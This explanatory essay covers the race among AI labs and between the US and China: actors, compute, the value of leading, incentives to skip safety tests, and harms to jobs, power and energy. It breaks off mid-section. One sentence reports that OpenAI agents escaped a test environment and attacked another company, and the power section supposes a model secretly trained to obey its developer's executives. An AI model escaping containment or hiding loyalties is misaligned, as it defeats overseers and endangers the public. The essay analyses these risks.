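# The race to build advanced AI and whether it can be reconciled with safety

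## What is the AI race, and who is in it?

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build or use more capable artificial intelligence (AI) sooner than their rivals. People have applied the phrase to everything from drones to chatbots, but in 2026 it mostly refers to two contests. In one, a handful of companies, most of them American, compete to train the most capable models. In the other, the United States and China compete for the economic and military strength they expect AI to bring. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, the historian Ferguson (2026) calls these "two barely controlled AI races". He estimates that about five companies are in the first, but says there could be as few as two or as many as a dozen.

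### The companies and the two states

People in the field call these companies frontier labs because they train the most capable AI models. The American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI researchers in 2021; Google, through its subsidiary Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. In China the best-known developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu. They compete for customers, investors and staff, since Ferguson estimates that the world has only hundreds of elite AI engineers and data scientists.

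The contest between the two states is harder to define, partly because it is unclear what winning would mean. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* summarises, and then questions, one view in Washington, which is that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) gains a permanent strategic advantage. On that view the sensible policy is to deny China advanced chips, which the Biden administration began to do in earnest in October 2022. Several of President Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close and had a different goal. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that winning meant a world running on American technology. Companies were divided along similar lines. At a September 2025 event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, Anthropic's chief executive,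 Dario Amodei, called selling chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that export controls should cover the most advanced chips but also wanted American technology to spread abroad.

### What the contest runs on

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a lab starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It runs an enormous amount of text and other data through the network and adjusts the values until the network predicts the data well. Further training rewards the model for completing tasks. The finished model can write, program and analyse, and it can increasingly work as an agent, carrying out long jobs on a computer with little supervision.

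All of this takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Compute decides much of the contest because a lab can use it to train a larger model, run more experiments beforehand, serve more customers, or let the model reason for longer before it answers. Compute is also scarcer than ideas. Ferguson's June 2026 list of constraints on the race includes the number of advanced chip factories, the number of machines that can print the finest circuits onto silicon, the supply of electricity, and the ability of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of spending in five years. American regulation was not on the list.

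Ideas still matter, and they spread faster than factories can be built. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but the release showed competitors that it worked, and DeepSeek released its own version, R1, four months later. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), by two American law professors, argues that the American lead had rested largely on compute until o1, which moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate with fewer chips.

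In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their own successors with less and less human involvement. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) explains that each upgrade makes a system better at finding the next one. This was speculation in 2018. By June 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Three months later, he attributed a sharp acceleration since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

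A hypothetical example shows why this could make a lead grow. Suppose two labs follow the same path six months apart, and capability on some scale doubles every year. The leader's system is then always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month, the follower is still six months behind, but the leader's system is 64 times as capable.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would go this way. They point out that returns to effort in technology normally diminish, and that hardware and electricity would remain bottlenecks however good the software became. They also argue that a rival whose own systems entered the same cycle would soon catch up. The 2026 acceleration is evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but a few months of fast progress can't show whether the speed-up will keep compounding once chips run short.

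### How each race feeds the other

Companies have used the rivalry with China to seek public money and oppose regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects examples going back to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to match it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restrictions on technologies like facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The campaign's website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan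 mentioned China more than 30 times. These examples can't show whether the fear of China is sincere, and the article grants that some of the people involved are true believers.

The US government has helped AI companies in return. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of data centres and more government purchases of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises this pattern, treating the arms-race frame as a political tool that weakens regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle. The strategic race between states thus loosens the limits on the commercial race between companies, and when American companies speed up as a result, Beijing has more evidence that the United States is racing.

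One anecdote gives that last step a little direct support. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant remarked that its opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The mechanism is familiar from other rivalries. International relations scholars call it the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself look like threats to the other, which responds in kind, and both end up less secure.

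Ferguson argues that if the superpowers eased their competition, the leading American companies would have less need to behave ruthlessly. This seems about half right. Détente would deprive the companies of their best argument against regulation, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for the same customers and investors, whatever Beijing did.

### How the idea spread

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race, predates most discussion of the subject. The paper, an Oxford technical report published in a journal in 2016, models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI, each able to go faster by skimping on safety. In 2015, a group of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning of "a global AI arms race" in autonomous weapons.

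The phrase reached a wide public in 2017. In July the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and in September Vladimir Putin declared that whoever led in AI would rule the world. *Wired*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg all ran "arms race" headlines in 2017 or 2018. These headlines give a somewhat misleading picture of the coverage as a whole. *Mainframes*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* between 2012 and 2019 for language that framed AI as a competition. The number of such articles grew, but their share of all AI articles had already peaked in 2015. In the United States, people in the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense most often used the frame to call for action.

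After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, talk of an AI race shifted from weapons to AGI. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, the head of the data company Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". In September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

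### Objections to the word

Scholars have objected to the term "arms race" for nearly as long as journalists have used it. Roff (2019), in *The frame problem*, asked the news media to drop the term because it misrepresents the competition among countries. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, gives the fullest reason. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, so countries that compete to adopt it across their economies are not stockpiling arms. It also warns of military risks, since a country that believes it is in a race may field systems it has not properly tested.

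The word "race" on its own has critics too. Arbel and Tokson object that AI competition has no finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but a country that pulls ahead in AI has to keep competing against rivals who copy what it has done.

Another objection is that China isn't in the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* argues that Chinese policy pursues long-term development goals. The Transformer article supports this by pointing out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint for AI, is about spreading applications through industry and never mentions AGI. The article isn't independent support, however, since it draws on a paper he co-wrote. There is also some evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan, from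 March 2026, mentions exploring paths towards it. But the companies have spent only a fraction of what American labs spend, and the plan's wording is cautious. It seems fair to conclude that China competes hard in AI, and that the idea of two governments racing to build AGI began in America.

These objections do not undermine the claim that there is a commercial race. Ó hÉigeartaigh asserts it in his own headline, and nobody in this literature disputes that the frontier labs are trying to build more capable AI before one another.

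Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that people are going fast but asks whether this is good for them, even on selfish grounds. If advanced AI may harm whoever builds it first, then "arms race" is the wrong description even of companies that are visibly racing.

### Four terms

Her doubt is about payoffs. In game theory and economics, a situation is zero-sum if whatever one party gains the others lose, as when friends play poker for money. It is non-zero-sum if the total depends on what the parties do, as when two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge and can either both get across or both end up in the river. People who describe AI as an arms race tend to treat it as zero-sum. Some of the competition is, since a customer who drops one chatbot for another is one company's loss and another's gain. But a cure for a disease would benefit nearly everybody, and a catastrophe would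 harm the winner of the race along with the losers.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. At a concert where the whole audience is standing, anyone who sits down sees nothing, so everyone keeps standing, though they would all see just as well if everyone sat. An equilibrium can therefore be an outcome that every player dislikes.

An externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as the sleep you lose when a neighbour has a late party. A lab that releases a risky model early collects the revenue, while most of the risk falls on people outside the company.

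### The puzzle

The people who run the frontier labs say they fear where the AI race is heading, but they continue to compete in it. Amodei is the clearest case. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and well. In September, when his company was in the lead by most accounts, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow down.

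He argues that holding back from AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast is reckless, so Anthropic has tried to show that a careful company can also succeed commercially. An older version of the argument, which a 2023 essay in Time examined critically, is that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one will take its place. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the same problem: neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay his company's sale.

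In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he notes that the call for a slower race comes from the company that is winning it, shortly before that company goes public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself.

The two accounts predict different behaviour. If the labs are trapped, they should welcome a limit that binds all of them, even if outsiders write and enforce it and the leader loses its advantage. If Karpf's suspicion is right, they will favour limits that they administer themselves and that preserve the current ranking. Sincere fear of the technology doesn't rule out the second pattern, because a chief executive can be frightened and still believe that his own company ought to lead.

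## What is leading worth, and what does falling behind cost?

The value of a lead in AI depends on what it is compared with, and the natural baseline is parity, where rivals hold roughly equal positions. The prize is what the leader gains relative to parity, and the loss from falling behind is what a laggard gives up relative to it. The two may differ in size, and people who favour racing often emphasise the loss. In the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the co-chairs of its AI commission call the opportunity enormous and the consequences of failing to lead "just as great". Executives from Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, which all profit from the race, sat on the commission. Readers can still judge the case for leading by examining the mechanisms it relies on.

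### How a lead could pay for itself

The simplest advantage of leading is commercial. The lab with the best model attracts the customers with the most valuable work and can charge them more. It spends the revenue on chips and data centres, raises more money on the promise of future revenue, and trains a better model. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market debut fits this pattern. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Over half of them used both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. A customer that has built its work around two products will be slower to leave.

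A lead may also speed up research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Its central estimate, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. Both figures are rough, and METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

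Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Arbel and Tokson's objection applies here too, since rivals could use their own AI to speed up research in the same way.

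Wide deployment could also bring in data and capital. Developers can learn from each use where a model fails and improve the next one. Putting AI to work across a country raises its output, and a richer country can afford more data centres.

The military argument for leading is about relative strength. The Atlantic Council commission notes that the United States used AI in at least two military operations, in Venezuela and Iran, and that models like Anthropic's Mythos have changed the outlook for cybersecurity. Because Anthropic was worried about cyberattacks, it first gave Mythos to a group of organisations to test and improve their defences. A state that has such a model before its enemies do can repair its own software while theirs is still vulnerable. This advantage shrinks once an enemy has a similar model and can make its own repairs. In the extreme case, a lead in AI becomes what the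 philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough for "complete world domination".

### When a lead becomes permanent

All of these loops have forces working against them. Rivals copy methods, hire away staff and buy the same chips. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) works out when the loops are stronger than these forces and when they are weaker. He models a leading bloc and a following bloc, and tracks the gaps between them in technology (how capable each bloc's AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work it does), and accumulated hardware and capital. The leader begins with a temporary head start. It has a decisive economic advantage if the gaps then keep widening by themselves until nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time.

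Each gap is a logarithm, so that 0 means parity and 1 means that the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. Write T for the technology gap and D for the deployment gap. Once the head start is over, and as long as chips are plentiful, the gaps change like this:

yearly change in T = a × T + b × D

yearly change in D = c × T + d × D

The number a is the rate at which the technology gap changes on its own, and d is the same rate for the deployment gap. Both are normally negative, because knowledge leaks and markets fill up. A value of −0.14 means a gap halves about every five years. The number b measures learning by doing, the improvement in technology that comes from running AI at scale, and c measures the extra deployment that better technology makes possible.

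If a is positive, the technology gap widens on its own through recursive self-improvement, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. A lead can also compound when a is negative, provided b × c is greater than a × d. Technology and deployment then reinforce each other faster than copying and saturation shrink the gaps. If both gaps would halve every five years when left alone, a × d is about 0.02, and the lead compounds once b and c both exceed 0.14. At that threshold, a leader with 2.7 times the follower's deployment would improve its relative technology by about 15% a year.

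Sytsma found that a chip shortage can protect the leader, although one would expect it to help the follower catch up by limiting how much AI the leader can deploy. The leader's higher income buys more hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves the technology and raises income again. The strength of this loop depends heavily on how much the leader reinvests. Suppose the technology gap would otherwise halve every five years and the hardware gap would close a little faster. If the leader puts the equivalent of 10% of its GDP a year into AI infrastructure, which Sytsma likens to wartime mobilisation, its lead keeps growing once b passes 0.14. If it puts in 1%, b would have to be about 2.7, and the highest value Sytsma simulated was 1.

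Slow capital markets delay the point at which better technology raises income, but they can't stabilise a lead that is already compounding.

Nobody knows the values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Head starts lasted between 3 and 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs converged. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. The rest counted as divergent, but after 20 years the leader was on average only 30% richer. With a hundredfold gap, if the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire GDP to match one year of that spending.

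These proportions depend on the ranges he chose. He drew *a* evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five runs in eight contained an intelligence explosion from the start. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, 82 ended in a hundredfold gap, or about one in eighteen.

The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several guesses. Better software currently doubles the effective power of a given amount of compute about every six months. Sytsma supposes that AI researchers make this progress four times as fast, that half of it matters for technology in his sense, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after rivals copy the rest. If the leader kept a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2.

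Sytsma acknowledges all this and says that his results are not forecasts. He also assumes that AI can replace human workers in any task, that the systems work reliably, and that nobody misuses them or loses control of them. The follower in his model never tries harder as it falls further behind. He notes that if it did, the runaway gaps would stop growing at some very large size. I conclude from the model that even a modest head start can be worth nearly everything if AI research compounds and the leader keeps most of the gains. Otherwise, it is usually worth little.

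Sytsma's model also supports the fear of waiting. When the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, strong chip controls and other restrictions on the leader's growth prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Acting earlier helped in both kinds of case.

### The White House and the second Great Divergence

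Historians use the term Great Divergence for the period when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 chapter by the president's economists, asks whether AI could cause a second one. It is explicit about the government's aim, quoting President Trump's promise that America, having started the AI race, "is going to win it".

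The economists' figures show a large American lead in inputs to AI. Private investment in 2024 came to $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although the Chinese state spent an estimated $56 billion on AI in 2025. By May 2025 the United States had about 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI. The effect on GDP is much less certain. Among the studies the chapter collects, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates a gain of about 1% over ten years, Goldman Sachs estimates 7%, and a paper for the Bank for International Settlements estimates between 20% and 45%. For comparison, the chapter puts the gain from the whole information technology revolution at about 14%.

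The economists argue that the lowest estimates have already proved too low, because AI investment raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This is weak evidence, because spending on a data centre counts towards GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it.

A bigger gap in the chapter is that it largely leaves out AI that can do everything human workers do, and concentrates on today's more limited systems. A lasting divergence is most plausible with the more capable kind, and the economists cite an estimate that growth would then reach 45% a year. For today's systems, the historical parallel suggests that adopting the technology matters more than leading. Britain industrialised first, but Belgium, Germany and the United States also ended up on the rich side of the Great Divergence because they adopted the new methods. The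 countries that lost out were those that didn't industrialise at all.

### What leading has earned so far

The companies' accounts are a more direct test. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, compares Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
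| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

The revenues aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Even so, Anthropic, the leader, is much stronger financially. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

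But OpenAI used to be the leader. It released ChatGPT first and had higher sales than Anthropic until this year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that Anthropic then passed it with the help of a popular coding tool. Even so, OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year, and in November it was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion. So far, then, being a close second has done it only modest harm.

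It may not stay that way, because the labs have made spending commitments they can meet only if they keep growing. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* compares this with $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. About $70 billion of the commitment is due within twelve months, roughly a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. If its customers moved to a competitor's better model, Anthropic would still owe the money, so committing this much to compete has made falling behind more expensive.

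### How fast a lead wears away

The value of leading also depends on how long the lead lasts. An opinion column, Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, argues that even a lab with a fully self-improving model might lead by only a month or two. The columnist points out that the top lab keeps changing, that labs hire one another's staff, and that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. Several Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the values set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without paying the developer.

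Competition of this kind drives down prices. The White House economists cite research showing that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls at least 9-fold a year, and 900-fold for some tasks. A lab that stops improving therefore loses its profit margin quickly. OpenAI has joined in the price-cutting, launching a model in October at half the price of two others in its range.

The erosion of a lab's lead in the market doesn't settle what leading is worth, however, because the models on sale are not the labs' best. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was higher than the company's published figure partly because METR could count models that Anthropic had not released. A lab could lose customers to cheaper rivals while its private lead in research grew. This should worry a follower most, and public rankings would be slow to reveal it.

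### Inventing and adopting

Another objection is that countries get rich by using a technology widely, whoever invents it. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* makes this case. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in new industries such as chemicals. The United States was better at spreading machine tools and engineering skills through ordinary factories, and it became the leading economy. Ding expects the gains from AI to depend on the same ability to spread a general-purpose technology across many industries.

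Current figures give him some support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* treats adopting AI as fairly independent of inventing it. It cites a Microsoft report on the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked near the top, while the United States, home of most frontier labs, ranked 24th. The article also warns that a country can lead in models and still fail to profit if others cut off the inputs. Nvidia's chips, for example, depend on minerals whose supply China dominates.

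Usage is a crude measure, since it counts a student asking for homework help the same as a factory redesigning its production line. According to the article, productivity gains are still more hoped for than certain. A European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025 found that only 7% used AI significantly, and the firms most often blamed a lack of skills.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think adoption is slow because people and organisations take time to change, and that this will determine how quickly AI has effects. In medicine, AI may well find drug candidates faster, but each drug must still go through clinical trials that take years. A country that reformed its trials could gain more than one that discovered slightly more molecules. The three also expect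 highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it hard for a leader to keep the benefits to itself.

This conflicts with Sytsma's RAND model, in which AI can take over any job, so better technology raises output as fast as a bloc can deploy it. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents produce research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If that gap persists, METR's estimate, which covers mostly tasks that are easy to check, overstates how much of AI research a lab can hand over to its models. But the gap could close. Sytsma's own extension of the model also suggests that a lasting economic advantage is still possible when AI replaces workers only imperfectly.

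The argument from adoption also gives governments more reason for restraint than it gives companies. A country can prosper by using models developed elsewhere, as Singapore seems to be doing, but a frontier lab's business depends on selling the most advanced models.

### Why a costly defeat strengthens the urge to race

A competitor's incentives depend on what it stands to lose by falling behind as well as on the size of the prize. Suppose parity with rivals is worth 0, winning is worth 100, and a lab has an even chance of winning. Skipping a safety test would save time and raise that chance to 60%. If the loser ends up with 0, the lab's expected payoff rises from 50 to 60, so skipping the test is worth 10.

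Now suppose the loser gets −100. An even chance is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100, which is 0. A 60% chance is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, which is 20. The odds and the prize are the same as before, but skipping the test is now worth twice as much. In general, a shortcut is worth the gain in probability times the sum of the prize and the loss from falling behind.

This can change what a lab does. If it thinks the test is worth 15, in accidents avoided and customers reassured, it will run the test when defeat would mean no loss and skip it when defeat would mean a loss of 100.

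A lab can have reason to cut corners even if winning is worth nothing. If the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −100, skipping the test still raises the expected payoff from −50 to −40. That is the same gain as when the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. Fear of losing may explain some reluctant racers better than greed does.

A lab's incentive to take risks depends only on what it believes is at stake. Talk of permanent dominance strengthens that incentive even if no lead would last, and so do the labs' enormous spending commitments. Anything that made losing less harmful would weaken it. For instance, a lab that fell behind but could still license the best models would have less reason to take risks.

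### Value created and value taken

The two versions of the example also differ in what the race produces. If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, the two together are 100 better off than at parity. If the loser gets −100 instead, the race is zero-sum, yet the incentive to skip the test is twice as strong.

In practice, a lead both creates new value and takes customers from rivals. When a customer switches chatbots, the only new value is how much better the second one is for that customer. Most of the sales growth in 2026 can't have come from switching, since sales rose steeply at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But sales are an imperfect measure of new value, because they leave out what users gain when prices collapse and include money that employers would otherwise have paid in wages.

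Military advantage is much closer to a pure transfer, because whatever makes one side more secure leaves the other more exposed. Advocates of American leadership reply that it also creates value by deterring wars and, in the Atlantic Council commission's view, by letting democratic values shape the global order for AI. People who share those values can reasonably count that as a gain, but the Chinese government would see it as a loss and race harder because of it.

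If a rival would have released an equally good model three months later, the leader's coming first gave people three months of earlier use, which can matter a great deal to a patient waiting for a drug. But most of what a company wins by being first, its customers and its valuation, depends on being ahead of the others, and the ranking would stay the same if every lab released its models three months later.

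## What does racing cost workers, democracy and the environment?

Much of what people fear from AI would happen without a race. A model that can do an accountant's job will compete with accountants whether it arrives in 2027 or 2032, and data centres need electricity whoever owns them. The effect of racing is the difference between what happens now and what would happen if developers who did not fear one another built the same technology. Racing can add to harms by bringing changes sooner than people can adjust to them, by leading several companies to pay separately for nearly the same thing, and by leading governments to exempt an industry from rules because they want it to win. The comparison always involves guesswork because nobody can observe the slower world, and in the case of political power it partly favours racing.

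### Jobs and wages

In 1860, 43% of American workers were in agriculture, and by 2015 only 1.2% were. White House economists cite these figures to show that economies create new occupations as old ones shrink, and add that most Americans now work in jobs that didn't exist before 1940. But agriculture's share of employment shrank slowly, by about 2.3% a year on average. If a career lasts 40 years, roughly 2.5% of an occupation's workers retire each year, so a decline at that pace can happen almost entirely through farmers' children choosing other work.

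Suppose automation removes a tenth of the remaining jobs every year in an occupation with 100 workers. After ten years, 35 jobs are left. About 25 of the workers have retired, so even if employers hired no beginners, 40 have had to find another line of work. If the same fall took forty years, retirements would account for nearly all of it, and hardly anyone would have to leave early.

The best evidence so far that AI affects employment concerns young workers, since employers who expect to need fewer people usually stop hiring beginners first. The White House economists cite research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found employment falling among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as coding and customer service. The same review also cites Gimbel and colleagues, who found no correlation between exposure to AI and unemployment, and Johnston and Makridis, who found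 that employment fell where AI could directly replace people but rose in sectors that rely on tasks AI can help with. American unemployment was 4.4% in December 2025, so the effect on employment as a whole was still too small to see. These findings predate the acceleration of 2026, so they are best used as a baseline for measuring later changes.

Productivity statistics can't settle the matter yet either, because a small effect today is consistent with AI transforming the economy in ten years and with it not doing so. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity figures, and the White House economists note that many of the gains of the 1990s came from investments made one or two decades earlier.

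Even if output rises, workers may not gain. Labour's share of income is the part of a country's income that workers receive as pay and benefits, while most of the rest goes to the owners of capital. If AI raised national income by 10% but labour's share fell from 60% to 50%, workers' total pay would drop by about 8%. In the United States the share has drifted down since about 2000, long before AI chatbots were in wide use, so a further fall wouldn't by itself prove that AI was responsible.

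The White House economists are fairly unconcerned about AI's effect on jobs because of Jevons' paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient engines led people to burn more coal. If AI makes a lawyer twice as productive and legal advice becomes much cheaper, people may want so much more of it that demand for lawyers rises. For this to happen, AI must raise productivity substantially, the savings must reach customers as lower prices, and demand must grow faster than the labour needed per unit shrinks. Employment of radiologists, whose jobs many people expected AI to take, is now at a record high.

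Amodei thinks AI may advance too fast for this mechanism to work. He sees a decent possibility of lasting job losses, and suspects they may be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. His case seems stronger for AI agents than for earlier tools. In Jevons' example, only coal could fuel the engines, whereas an agent that makes legal advice cheap can also supply the extra advice people then want. The White House economists concede that AI could break the historical pattern if it learns to work as independently as people do.

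If Amodei is right about the technology, losses on that scale would come at any speed, and racing would only bring them sooner. Even that could matter a great deal, because people may have too little time to adapt. By the time a student who began a four-year computing degree in 2022, when ChatGPT came out, had graduated, AI wrote most of the code at the major AI companies. Legislatures have the same problem. Amodei thinks that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a system that outperforms experts in most fields.

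If firms adopt AI as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, a model that arrives two years earlier won't cause anyone to lose their job two years earlier. Most technologies have spread slowly, which may be why AI's effects on jobs are still hard to find. Agents may spread faster, because a firm has to reorganise itself around a new machine but can give an agent much the same instructions it gave an employee.

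Slower AI development has drawbacks too, since it would delay cheaper services and better medicines. Most of the people waiting for these are not the people who would lose their jobs, so Amodei wants governments to slow job losses directly, with measures such as tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs and insurance that tops up the pay of people forced into worse jobs.

### Power

A lead in AI can turn into political power by fairly ordinary means. The leading company earns more than its rivals and can spend more on lobbying. If the army, the tax office and the hospitals all run on its models, the government will also find it harder to punish the company. Amodei compares this to the East India Company, a trading firm that acquired an army and ruled much of India. He worries that neither governments nor companies, including his own, can safely have sole charge of very capable AI.

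Even a short lead could matter. The labs keep their best models to themselves for a while, so a few hundred people may have tools that no judge, journalist or member of parliament can use. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He is comparing countries, but a gap within one country would work the same way.

In the extreme case, a small group could use AI to take over a state. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation, and people sometimes refuse. The hardliners' coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because an elite KGB unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. A general with a fully automated drone army wouldn't depend on soldiers who might refuse. A president could also find every likely opponent without many people's help, since an AI system could infer private opinions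 from data that is already for sale. A developer might even train a model to secretly obey the company's executives, and the model would do so in every ministry that bought it.

People could also lose influence without anyone seizing it, a process some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Companies treat workers and customers well for similar reasons. As AI does more of the work, these reasons weaken. Some oil states offer a rough parallel. Rulers who can live on oil revenue need taxpayers' consent less, though political scientists disagree about how strong the effect is.

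A coup has a date and a culprit, and it usually breaks a law, so courts and soldiers know what to resist. If people lost influence to AI gradually, there might be no date, culprit or broken law. Each step could be a sensible decision to let an AI system handle loans, benefit claims or sentencing advice, and elections could continue throughout. This affects which remedies would help. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures, that governments should never use them against their own citizens, and that anyone facing legal action by the state should have AI as good as the state's. The first two would make a coup harder, but only the third does much about gradual loss of influence, and only in disputes with the government.

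Racing makes a coup easier in some ways, because labs keep their lead secret and governments in a hurry exempt AI from normal oversight. But a close race among several companies is a safeguard, since a would-be dictator with one company's model would face opponents with another's. A slowdown that merged the labs into a single national project would remove that protection. In the gradual case, competition causes most of the damage. A bank that keeps human loan officers loses business to one that replaces them with AI, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Slower AI research would give people more time to notice this, but it wouldn't change the incentive to hand decisions to AI.

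### Electricity, carbon and water

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh the world consumed, going by the total in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Consumption by data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%.

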